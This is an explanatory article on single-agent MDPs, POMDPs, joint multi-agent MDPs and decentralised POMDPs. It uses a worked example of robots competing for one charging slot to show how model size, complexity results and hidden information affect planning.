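# Modelling many interacting agents: the single joint Markov decision process and the decentralised POMDP

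## Decision processes, hidden states and an example with a shared charger

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision maker, called an agent, who acts repeatedly in a world where outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step the agent sees the current situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new situation. Operations researchers, economists and ecologists use MDPs for planning. The MDP is also the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward by trial and error.

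An MDP has one agent. Researchers extend it in two main ways to model several agents acting in the same world. A joint MDP treats the group as if a single controller saw everything and chose every action. In a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), each agent chooses its actions using only its own past actions and observations. Most parts of both models come from the single-agent theory.

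That theory goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, set out to treat "multi-stage decision processes", in which a set of numbers describes a physical system at each moment and somebody has to make decisions about it at certain times. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian decision process*, then analysed a recurrence from S. E. Dreyfus's work on replacing industrial equipment. Replacement is a good first example of such a process because the owner must choose between saving money today by keeping the old machine and paying now to have a better one tomorrow.

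### States, actions and values

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by four components:

- a finite set $S$ of states, where a state describes the situation at one moment;
- a finite set $A$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
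- a reward function $R(s, a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$.

If the problem ends after a fixed number of steps, that number is the horizon $H$.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so also knowing earlier states would not change them. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, requiring the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. If a battery drains faster the more often it has been charged, "battery high" is not a Markov state, but "battery high, charged 40 times" may be. A modeller can usually get the Markov property by adding information to the state, but this makes $S$ larger.

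The same chapter defines the environment as whatever the agent cannot change at will, even if it is inside the agent's body. A robot's battery is therefore part of the environment.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for each state at each step. Its value $V^\pi_t(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from step $t$ to the end if it is in state $s$ at step $t$ and follows $\pi$. Over a finite horizon this sum is always finite, so it needs no discount factor (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). Problems without an end do need a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, and the modeller multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. This gives the same expected total as leaving rewards undiscounted in a world that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step.

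To find the best policy, start at the end. On the last step the future is worth nothing, so the agent should take whichever action pays most at once. One step earlier, each action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, and those values are already known. The agent takes the action with the highest sum, and the calculation moves back another step. In symbols, with $V_{H+1}(s) = 0$ for every state,

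$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \max_a Q_t(s,a).$$

This is the Bellman equation. $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of acting optimally from now on. Solving the equation from $t = H$ down to $t = 1$ is called backward induction, or value iteration.

An agent never has to randomise to act optimally because, as Chen and colleagues note, there is always a single deterministic policy that is best from every state and at every step. The best action can depend on how many steps remain, even if the rules of the world never change. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that an agent on its last step will generally choose very differently from one with many steps left.

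### The charger example

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a well-known small MDP, Sutton and Barto's recycling robot. The robot collects cans in an office, has a battery that is either high or low, and decides whether to search, wait or recharge. Later papers add more robots. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) has two, which must work together to lift large cans. Each sees its own battery level but not the other's. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) uses a similar office in which battery levels are hidden in the same way.

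The charger example keeps the hidden batteries but replaces the large can with a single charging slot, for which $n$ robots compete. Each robot's battery is either High or Low, and starts Low with probability 1/2, independently of the others. At every step, each robot either works or tries for the slot. If only one robot tries, it gets the slot. If several try, one of them gets it, chosen uniformly at random.

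| Battery now | What happens | Reward | Battery at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | works | 3 | High or Low, probability 1/2 each |
| Low | works | 1 | Low |
| High | tries and gets the slot | 0 | High |
| Low | tries and gets the slot | 0 | High |
| High | tries and misses | 0 | High or Low, probability 1/2 each |
| Low | tries and misses | 0 | Low |

A robot sees only its own battery before each choice, including the first, and whether it got the slot after each try. The message about the slot adds information, because a High robot that tries and is still High afterwards could not otherwise tell whether it charged or stayed High by luck. The state of the whole world is the list of all $n$ batteries. Each robot sees only one entry, which makes the problem with several robots different in kind, not just in size.

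With one robot none of that arises. The robot sees the whole state, it gets the slot whenever it tries, and the example is an ordinary MDP with two states and two actions. Take a horizon of two steps. On the last step working beats trying whatever the battery, so

$$V_2(\text{High}) = 3, \qquad V_2(\text{Low}) = 1.$$

Now the first step. A Low robot that works earns 1 and stays Low, for a total of $1 + 1 = 2$. If it charges instead, it earns nothing now but is High at the last step, for a total of $0 + 3 = 3$. It should charge. A High robot that works earns 3 and then faces an even chance of being High or Low:

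$$Q_1(\text{High}, \text{work}) = 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 5.$$

Trying would give it only $0 + 3 = 3$, so it should work. Hence $V_1(\text{High}) = 5$ and $V_1(\text{Low}) = 3$. Before it looks at its battery, a robot can expect the average of the two, 4.

The best action depends on the time left. The Low robot charges at the first step, but a robot that is Low at the last step should work, because there is no later step in which it could benefit from a full battery.

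The same pattern holds for longer horizons. With $k$ steps left, a lone robot's optimal value is $2k + 1$ if its battery is High and $2k - 1$ if it is Low, as substituting these values into the Bellman equation confirms. A High battery is therefore always worth 2 more than a Low one. When a Low robot charges, it gives up 1 in reward from work but gains 2 from the next step on, a net gain of 1 whenever there is a next step.

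The Bellman equation is unnecessary for a problem with two steps, but it soon becomes useful as the number of steps grows. Over ten steps the lone robot has $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, a little over a million, because it chooses between two actions in each of two states at each step. Backward induction with the Bellman equation finds the best of them with at most 80 multiplications, one for each combination of step, state, action and next state.

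### When the agent cannot see the state

Backward induction produces a policy that takes the state as its input, so an agent that cannot see the state cannot follow it. Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) was an early treatment of this case, and three decades later Kaelbling and colleagues brought the operations-research work on it into artificial intelligence. Their motivating example is a robot in a large office building. Its wheels slip and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner, so it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner but not know which floor it is on.

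A partially observable MDP (POMDP) extends an MDP with a set of observations and an observation probability $O(o \mid a, s')$, the chance that the agent observes $o$ after taking action $a$ and arriving in state $s'$. The definition also needs a starting distribution $b_0$ over states, since the agent no longer sees its starting state.

The complete record of past actions and observations gives an agent enough information to choose its next action. The latest observation alone is not enough, because the agent would do the same thing in every corridor that looked alike. A best guess at the state is not enough either, because the right action can depend on how sure the agent is. A robot with a 40 per cent best guess may need to stop and read a sign, while a robot that is 99 per cent sure should drive on. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026)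 describes how to turn any POMDP into an MDP by treating each history of actions and observations as a state, but the number of possible histories multiplies with every step.

For a single agent there is a shorter summary that loses nothing. A belief $b$ is a probability distribution over states, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, call it a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions: an agent that remembers only its belief can do as well as one that remembers its entire history. It does not even need the history to keep the belief up to date. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief from the old one:

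$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the update as a prediction followed by a correction. The sum in the numerator is the prediction, which applies the transition probabilities to the old belief to get the probability of each state before the agent makes its new observation. The factor $O(o \mid a, s')$ is the correction, which gives more weight to states in which the actual observation was likely. The denominator is the total probability of that observation, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to 1.

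Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is a goal. The agent can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three cells look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three cells other than the goal. It moves east twice and does not see the goal either time.

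| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Goal | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| First move east, prediction | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| No goal seen, correction | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Second move east, prediction | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| No goal seen, correction | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

After two moves the agent is fairly confident that it is in the last cell, against the east wall, although none of its observations distinguish that cell from the first two. It inferred its position entirely from what it did not see and its knowledge of its own actions.

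Once the agent has a belief, it is back on familiar ground. The belief itself obeys the Markov property, so one can treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP, and the Bellman equation carries over:

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V_{t+1}(b') \Big],$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief after $a$ and $o$. It may look as if the agent now collects reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues raise this worry themselves and answer it: because the agent computes its belief from a correct model, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, and the reward is the true expected reward. The answer depends on the model being correct. An agent with wrong transition probabilities really would be planning for imaginary income.

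A variation on the charger example shows what hidden information costs. Let one robot be alone for two steps with a broken battery gauge, and let $b$ be its probability of being Low. At the last step it should work regardless, for an expected $3 - 2b$. At the first step it can charge, which earns 0 but makes it High for certain, for a total of 3. Or it can work. That earns $3 - 2b$ on average and leaves it Low with probability $b + \tfrac12(1-b) = \tfrac12(1+b)$, so that the last step brings another $2 - b$. (Its pay would tell it what its battery had been, but at the last step it works whatever it has learned.) The value is therefore

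$$V_1(b) = \max(5 - 3b,\; 3),$$

and the robot should charge only if $b$ is above 2/3.

At the usual starting belief of 1/2, the robot works and expects a reward of 3.5, whereas a robot with a working gauge expects 4, so the gauge is worth 0.5. It would be worth nothing to a robot already sure of its battery's state, and the most, 2/3, to one whose belief is exactly at the switching point. As a function of $b$, the value is the higher of two straight lines, one for each sensible plan. Kaelbling and colleagues show that every finite-horizon POMDP has a convex, piecewise linear value function, though usually with far more than two pieces.

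## What a single joint MDP assumes, and how it grows

The most direct way to put several agents into an MDP is to treat them as a single agent. In this joint MDP, each state describes the whole world and each action lists what every agent does. Craig Boutilier introduced the model as the multiagent MDP in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), and described it as a special cooperative game in which all agents share the same utility function.

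The common complaint that a single MDP cannot model many interacting agents combines three claims that need separate tests. The joint model may be too large to store or solve, the agents may be unable to see the joint state, and they may not all want the same thing. A faster computer helps only with size, so it matters which of these is the obstacle in a given problem.

### One controller for the whole team

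*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) defines the joint MDP as an ordinary finite-horizon MDP with a set of $n$ agents added. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions $A_i$, and the action $a$ in the transition probabilities and rewards is a joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ from the set $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$. The whole team shares one reward function $R(s, a)$. The Bellman equation is the same, except that the maximum is over joint actions.

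Oliehoek and Amato suggest thinking of the joint MDP as an ordinary MDP in which a "puppeteer" sees the state and picks every agent's action. The solution assigns a joint action to each state at each step. Taking one agent's part of each joint action gives a rule for that agent, but the rule still takes the entire state as input.

Suppose the charger example has two robots and two steps, and the team's reward is the sum of the robots' rewards. Both robots should work at the last step. The controller's best choices at the first step are as follows.

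| Batteries at the first step | Best joint action | Team's total over both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both High | both work | 10 |
| One High, one Low | the Low robot charges, the High robot works | 8 |
| Both Low | either robot charges, the other works | 5 |

If both batteries are Low, the robot that works earns 1 now and the pair earns $3 + 1$ at the last step, for a total of 5. If both robots work, or both try for the slot, the total is 4. The four starting states are equally likely, so before seeing either battery, the controller can expect a total of $(10 + 8 + 8 + 5)/4 = 7.75$.

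With $n$ robots, the controller sends one Low robot to the slot if any robot is Low, and has all the others work. A robot that works at both steps earns 3.5 on average. Charging adds 1 if at least one robot is Low, which happens with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. The value is therefore $3.5n + 1 - 2^{-n}$.

The word "either" in the table does not specify which robot charges when both batteries are Low. Suppose there is no controller, and each robot sees both batteries and solves the equation for itself. Each finds two equally good joint actions. If each picks the one in which it charges, both try for the slot and the total drops from 5 to 4. Boutilier considers two remedies, conventions that a designer imposes in advance and methods by which the agents learn to coordinate. For the charger, a convention such as "the robot with the lower number charges" is enough. So a joint MDP does not strictly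 need a controller, provided that the agents all see the state and break ties in the same way.

### How the tables grow

Suppose each agent has $k$ possible local states and $m$ actions, and the state of the world is just the list of local states. Then there are $k^n$ states and $m^n$ joint actions. The transition table needs one number for every combination of state, joint action and next state, which makes

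$$k^n \cdot m^n \cdot k^n = (k^2 m)^n$$

entries. Every extra agent multiplies the table by $k^2 m$. In the charger example $k$ and $m$ are both 2, so the factor is 8.

| Robots | States | Joint actions | Entries in the transition table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 1.07 billion |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ |

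At eight bytes a number, the table for ten robots takes 8.6 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop, but the table for twenty takes more than nine billion gigabytes. Computing time grows in the same way, because each step of backward induction uses every entry once. At a billion multiplications a second, planning ten steps ahead takes about eleven seconds for ten robots and 365 years for twenty.

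Many of these entries are zero; for instance, a Low robot that works never becomes High. Without the zeros, about 152 million entries remain for ten robots and $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ for twenty. The number of entries grows faster if each robot has more battery levels and actions than in the charger example. With ten battery levels and five actions, each added robot multiplies the number of entries by 500 instead of 8, and ten robots need about $10^{27}$ entries.

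The number of states also grows exponentially when a single decision maker looks after many things. An administrator of 20 computers, each either working or broken, faces 1,048,576 states, as many as the controller of 20 robots. But an administrator who can reboot only one machine at a time has just 21 actions, while the robots' controller has more than a million. The large set of actions is the part of the problem specific to having many agents.

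### Storing the model compactly

A transition table holds a separate number for every combination of state, joint action and next state, even if a few regularities determine them all. A factored representation stores those regularities instead. It describes the state with a set of variables, such as each robot's battery level, and records only what directly affects each variable. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that such descriptions can be very compact when each action affects relatively few features of the state.

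The usual tool is a dynamic Bayesian network. To build one, draw every variable twice, once for the current step and once for the next, and connect each next-step variable to the current variables that directly affect it, which are its parents. Each next-step variable then needs only a small table of probabilities, with a row for each combination of its parents' values. For a given joint action $a$, the probability of a whole next state is the product

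$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_i P_a(x_i' \mid u_i),$$

where $x_i'$ is the next value of variable $i$ and $u_i$ stands for the current values of its parents.

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with an administrator who looks after four computers in a ring and earns money at each step for every computer that works. Whether a computer works at the next step depends only on its own condition, the condition of the one before it in the ring, and whether the administrator reboots it. A rebooted computer always works at the next step. Without a reboot, a working computer keeps working with probability 0.95 if the one before it works and 0.475 if that one has failed. A failed computer recovers with probability 0.0475 or 0.0238 in the same two cases.

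These are eight numbers per machine, four with a reboot and four without, so 32 describe the whole system. The full table has 16 states, five actions and 16 next states, or 1,280 entries. For 40 machines, the per-machine description needs 320 numbers and the full table needs about $5 \times 10^{25}$.

The charger example does not factor as easily, because the robots share a slot. If two Low robots both try, exactly one of them ends up High, so their next battery levels are not independent and the product formula fails. We can fix this by adding a few helper variables that track, as we go through the robots in order, how many have tried and which one is the provisional winner. The first robot to try becomes the provisional winner, the second replaces it with probability 1/2, the third replaces the current one with probability 1/3, and so on, so every robot that tried is equally likely to win.

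Each of these updates depends only on the previous count, the previous winner and one robot's action. Once there is a final winner, the six rows of the table that defines the example give each robot's next battery separately. For 20 robots, these small tables together have fewer than 10,000 rows, compared with $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ entries in the full one. The team's reward also factors, since it is a sum of terms that each involve one robot's battery and action.

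So the joint model is often small enough to write down, even for a big team, but it may still be too hard to solve.

### Why a small model can have a large solution

A compact description of the world does not guarantee a compact description of what to do in it, as the ring of computers shows. At the last step, the value of a state is a sum of small terms, one for each working machine. One step earlier, the expected reward from machine $i$ depends on two machines and the administrator's action, so for any fixed action the total is still a sum of small terms. But the best machine to reboot depends on the condition of all the others, and taking the maximum over the administrator's choices turns the small terms into a single function of every machine in the ring. In general, a function of 40 yes-or-no variables takes $2^{40}$ numbers to write down.

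The optimal value function can sometimes be stored more compactly. In the charger example, the robots are interchangeable, so the optimal value depends only on how many batteries are Low, and $n + 1$ numbers per step are enough. A factored representation does not guarantee this in general.

Complexity theory makes the point precise by measuring an algorithm's running time against the length of the problem's description. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that finding an optimal policy is P-complete for MDPs written out as full tables. An algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the tables, but the problem is among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time, so using many processors in parallel most likely cannot speed it up much.

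Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that deciding whether a successful plan exists for a factored description is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. If plans may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, or among the hardest solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These results are for a single planner, but the problem is at least as hard for teams, because a single planner is the special case of a joint MDP in which every agent but one has only one possible action.

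*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) compares the results for tables and for factored descriptions. Because EXP has been proved strictly larger than P, no algorithm can solve every factored MDP in time polynomial in the length of its description. Factoring does not make the MDP itself harder. It makes the description exponentially shorter, so a running time that is polynomial in the size of the table is exponential in the length of the factored description.

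Goldsmith and colleagues also remark that in some domains every successful plan would take exponential space to write down, and that knowing such a plan exists is not very useful. They therefore ask whether there is a good plan short enough to write down. For plans without loops, this question is thought to be easier than the general problem, but it is still hard. Even checking whether a given plan succeeds often enough is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is satisfied by most assignments of true and false to its variables.

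In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues constructed a family of factored MDPs for which no polynomial-size circuit computes an optimal policy, or even a policy whose expected reward comes within a polynomial factor of the best. This is worse than a solution being hard to find, because a hard problem can still have a short answer. If a graph has a valid colouring with three colours, for example, that colouring is quick to write down, however long it takes to find. The proof assumes that some problems solvable in polynomial memory have no polynomial-size circuits, which most complexity theorists believe.

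The construction turns a conversation between a verifier and a prover into an MDP. The verifier, which has limited computing power, tosses coins, questions the all-powerful prover, and then accepts or rejects. The state of the MDP is the verifier's memory, with one variable for each bit. The agent's actions are the prover's replies, and the agent earns a reward only if the verifier accepts. Each bit of memory depends on only a few bits one step earlier, so the MDP has a very compact network. Yet by earlier theorems, such conversations can settle every problem solvable in polynomial memory. If a small circuit could produce good replies, it could replace the prover, and running the conversation repeatedly would give small circuits for all those problems, which contradicts the assumption.

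Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap for constant-depth circuits. In the broad class of MDPs they describe, constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can represent the transitions and rewards, but representing the optimal $Q$ requires exponential size.

All of these are worst-case results, and an MDP that simulates a computer's memory is not much like an office full of robots. When agents interact mostly with their neighbours, approximation can go a long way. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, replace the value function of a joint MDP with a weighted sum of small functions, each of which involves only a few variables. Finding the best joint action for four agents may then mean maximising a sum like

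$$Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4).$$

Agent 4's action appears in only two of the terms. For every combination of $a_2$ and $a_3$, the algorithm finds agent 4's best reply and stores the resulting combined value of those two terms, which leaves a maximisation over three agents. It removes agent 3 and then agent 2 in the same way, chooses $a_1$, and reads off the other actions in reverse order. Computation grows exponentially only with the largest number of agents whose actions must be considered together in any one step, not with the size of the team. The same elimination method shrinks the linear program that chooses the weights.

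Guestrin and colleagues tested the method on networks of computers with one agent per machine. With 30 agents, the problem had over $10^{28}$ states and about a billion joint actions. For each type of network, the running time grew only linearly with the number of agents. They compared policies on two types of network, and on both, the method's policies earned more reward than those of two earlier methods in which agents share rewards or values, and came close to an upper bound on the optimum. However, the approximation is not guaranteed to be good in general, and on a network called a "ring of rings", the richer version of the method needed too much computation to run because it had to consider too many agents together.

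The charger example would also be hard to handle with this method. With a single slot, each robot's chance of charging depends on what all the others do, so one term of the sum contains all $n$ actions. To avoid this, a planner has to use the fact that only the number of rivals matters, not which robots they are.

### One reward for agents with different goals

So far the robots have been a team. Suppose instead that they have different owners, each of whom cares only about their own robot's reward. Both batteries are Low with two steps to go, and both robots can see this, so neither lacks information. Both will work at the last step. The first step is then a small game, and each cell of its payoff table gives robot 1's expected total reward followed by robot 2's.

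| | Robot 2 works | Robot 2 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 works | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Robot 1 tries | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |

If both try, each has an even chance of being High at the last step, which is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 2$. Trying is therefore never worse for a robot than working, and is better if the other robot works. Two selfish robots may well both try, for a total of 4, although 5 was available.

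A joint MDP cannot reproduce this behaviour by adding up the two rewards, whatever positive weights the modeller puts on them. When only robot 1 tries, it gets more than when both try, and robot 2 gets no less, so the weighted sum is higher. The modeller could invent another reward function that makes it optimal for both to try, but that function would no longer describe what either owner wants.

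Oliehoek and Amato point out that when each agent has its own reward, there is no optimal joint policy, because optimality is not defined. The standard replacement is a Nash equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. A problem can have several equilibria, with no clear way to say which is best. In the table above, every cell except the one in which both robots work is an equilibrium.

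This objection to the joint MDP is correct, but it also applies to the Dec-POMDP, which has a single reward for the whole team. When agents have separate goals and the state is hidden, the appropriate model is a partially observable stochastic game, which is a Dec-POMDP in which each agent has its own reward function.

### A controller who sees what no agent sees

When the robots are back on one team and each again sees only its own battery, no pair of rules can match the controller's choices for two robots in all four states. If exactly one robot is Low, the controller has that robot charge. If both are Low, it has one charge and the other work. But a Low robot cannot tell these situations apart, so it has to do the same thing in both. If both robots charge whenever they are Low, they collide when both are Low. If one of them works when it is Low, it misses its chance to charge when the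 other is High.

The robots lack the input they need to look up their actions in the exact solution. More computing power would not help, because the problem has only four states and the solution fits in a table of three rows.

The robots could learn the joint state by communicating. If every robot broadcasts its battery level before each decision, with no penalty, delay or error, then every robot knows the joint state and the joint MDP is the right model. Whether the information premise holds therefore depends on the application. In Oliehoek and Amato's example of robots that collect rubbish in an office, the robots should share some important information but not communicate constantly, because this could overload the office's wireless network and would waste energy.

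Approximate solutions can require less observation and communication. In the method of Guestrin and colleagues, each agent needs to see only the variables in its own part of the approximate value function, and it exchanges messages with only some of the other agents. In the simplest version, the agents don't communicate while they act. The method still assumes that each agent can see the variables it needs, which in the charger example may include other robots' batteries.

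With full observation and a shared reward, the joint MDP is a correct model of many agents, and its only defect is its size. Without full observation, it describes a controller that does not exist, but that controller's value is still an upper bound on what the real agents can achieve. This is because a controller that sees everything can imitate any joint policy for agents with separate information. It can track what each agent would have observed, drawing noisy observations at random with the right probabilities, and order the action that agent would have chosen. Imitation gives the same expected reward as the agents' own policy, and the controller may be able to do better.

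Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) proved a finer version of this in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*. A controller that sees the state does at least as well as one that only receives all the agents' observations. The second controller does at least as well as agents who learn each other's observations one step late, and they do at least as well as agents who never learn them. In the charger example the two controllers do equally well, because all the batteries together make up the state.

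For two robots and two steps, the upper bound is the 7.75 from before. Robots that always work earn 7 without needing any information about each other, so the best joint policy for robots with private batteries earns between 7 and 7.75. For ten robots the range is 35 to just under 36, so splitting the information lowers their total reward over two steps by less than 1, which is under 3 per cent of what a controller that sees every battery would earn. The range is wider over longer horizons because the slot can be useful at more steps. Finding the optimum within it takes a model in which each robot acts only on what it has seen itself.

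## The decentralised POMDP and what each agent may act on

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), which Bernstein, Givan and colleagues named and defined in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*.

### The definition

A Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon consists of

- $n$ agents;
- a finite set $S$ of states and a starting distribution $b_0$ over them;
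- a finite set $A_i$ of actions for each agent $i$, combined into joint actions $a$ as in a joint MDP;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$;
- a finite set $\Omega_i$ of observations for each agent $i$, where one observation per agent makes up a joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$;
- observation probabilities $O(o \mid a, s')$;
- a single reward function $R(s, a)$ for the whole team;
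- a horizon $H$.

At each step, all the agents act simultaneously. The next state depends on the joint action, so an agent that knows only its own action does not know the probability of each next state. Agent $i$ then receives its own part $o_i$ of the joint observation, and never sees the other agents' observations or actions. These parts can depend on each other. For instance, if one robot learns that it got the charging slot, the other cannot have got it too.

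The agents do not see the reward while they act. Oliehoek and Amato explain that a reward could reveal information about the state, and that anything an agent can learn from belongs in its observations. In the charger example, suppose a Low robot works and earns 1. If it then saw that the two-robot team had earned 4, it would know the other robot's battery had been High.

The charger example needs two small adjustments to fit this definition. First, the robots see their batteries before their first choice, but under the usual definition agents observe nothing until after their first action. We can add a step at the start in which each robot only reads its battery. Second, the message about the slot can depend on the batteries before the step. If both robots try and both end up High, either may have won if both started High, but if one started Low, that one must have won. Bernstein and colleagues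 allow for this by letting the observation probabilities depend on the old state as well. With the now more common $O(o \mid a, s')$, the state also has to record which robot last got the slot.

### Policies on local histories

By step $t$, agent $i$ has a local history

$$h_i^t = (a_i^1, o_i^2, a_i^2, o_i^3, \dots, a_i^{t-1}, o_i^t),$$

with any initial observation placed in front. Its policy $\pi_i$ maps each local history to an action, and a joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ has one such policy for each agent. This rules out most ways of assigning joint actions to combinations of histories, because an agent must do the same thing whenever its own history is the same, whatever the others have seen.

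A single agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief over states. An agent in a Dec-POMDP cannot use the same formula to update a belief, because the formula requires the joint action and joint observation, and the agent generally sees only its own. Its policy therefore generally takes its whole local history as input.

Authors differ on whether a policy may be random. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), each agent draws its action from a distribution that depends on its past actions and observations. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) use deterministic policies that depend only on past observations.

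Oliehoek and colleagues proved that, over a finite horizon, a team can achieve its best expected reward with deterministic policies that depend only on each agent's own observations. An agent that randomises as it acts could equally well draw a complete deterministic policy at random before it starts. The team's expected reward is then an average over deterministic joint policies, and the best of them is at least as good as the average. An agent with a deterministic policy can also work out its past actions from its observations, so it does not need to record them. With three actions, two observations and three steps, this reduces the number of histories a policy must cover from 43 to 7.

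### The value of a joint policy

Write $h = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$ for the list of all local histories, and let $a = (\pi_1(h_1), \dots, \pi_n(h_n))$ be the joint action that a deterministic joint policy $\pi$ selects. With $V^\pi_{H+1} = 0$, the expected reward from step $t$ to the end is

$$V^\pi_t(s, h) = R(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \sum_{o} O(o \mid a, s')\, V^\pi_{t+1}(s', hao),$$

where $hao$ is the list after every agent has added its own action and observation to its history. The value of the joint policy is the average over starting states,

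$$V(\pi) = \sum_s b_0(s)\, V^\pi_1(s, h^1),$$

where $h^1$ is the list of empty histories.

No agent can see the state $s$, but this formula can still use it because a planner can do the calculation before the agents start, averaging over everything that might happen.

The recursion evaluates a fixed joint policy, so unlike the Bellman equation it has no maximum. If we put a maximum over joint actions inside it, each agent's action could depend on the state and on the other agents' histories, as if a single controller saw everything. We therefore have to maximise outside the recursion, over complete joint policies, which is much of the reason Dec-POMDPs are hard to solve.

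The agents in a decentralised POMDP need not plan separately. Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the model only requires the agents to be able to carry out the policy separately, and leaves open how the policy is found. Usually, one computer with the full model plans for everyone in advance and gives each agent its policy. While acting, each agent knows the joint policy and its own history, but not the other agents' histories.

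### The charger with private batteries

We can now find the best joint policy for two robots and two steps. As before, both robots should work at the last step, so only the first step needs a decision. A rule for that step tells a robot what to do if it is High and what to do if it is Low. Each robot has four possible rules, so there are 16 pairs.

A High robot should work, as it does when it is alone, since trying for the slot could also get in the other robot's way. The remaining question is which robots should try for the slot when they are Low. The table gives the team's expected total over both steps for every starting state.

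| Batteries at the first step | Controller who sees both | Neither ever tries | Only robot 1 tries when Low | Both try when Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both High | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot 1 Low, robot 2 High | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Robot 1 High, robot 2 Low | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Both Low | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 7.75 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

By symmetry, having only robot 2 try also gives 7.5. So the best the robots can do with private batteries is 7.5, which is 0.25 less than the controller gets.

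Each of the two kinds of best policy earns as much as the controller in three of the four states and 1 less in the other. Each state has probability 1/4, so the expected gap is 1/4. The batteries, the slot, the rewards and the starting probabilities are the same in every column, so only the difference in information causes the gap.

Tossing coins does not help. If robot $i$ tries with probability $p_i$ when it is Low, the team expects

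$$7 + \tfrac12\big[1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\big],$$

which is never more than 7.5. A coin that both robots can see would not help either, since it would only mix joint policies that are each worth 7.5 or less. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, do use such a shared source of randomness, but for agents with limited memory, which may not be able to carry out the best deterministic policy.

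As in the earlier tie between two Low robots, the robots have to agree on a plan beforehand. If each picks the plan in which only the other one charges, neither ever charges and the team gets 7.

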